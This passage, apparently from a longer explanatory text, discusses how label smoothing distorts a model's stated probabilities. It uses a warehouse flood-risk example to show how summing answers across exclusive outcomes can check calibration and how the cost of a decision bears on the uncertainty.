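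Until then, the user can report a range and the assumption behind each end. Suppose a model trained with α = 0.1 gives a 5.9% chance that a river will flood a warehouse this year. If the network followed the ideal line for label smoothing, the true probability is 1%. If the smoothing only offset the network's overconfidence, 5.9% may be about right. To help choose between these explanations, the user could divide the river's possible highest levels into ten ranges, exactly one of which must occur, ask the model a separate yes/no question about each, and add up the probabilities. A sum near 1.4 would support the 1% estimate, and a sum near 1 would support 5.9%.

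Whether the user needs to narrow the range depends on the decision. If a flood would cost $10 million, a $50,000 temporary barrier that prevents the damage is worth buying at either end of the range. A $200,000 barrier is worth buying only if the probability of a flood is above 2%.
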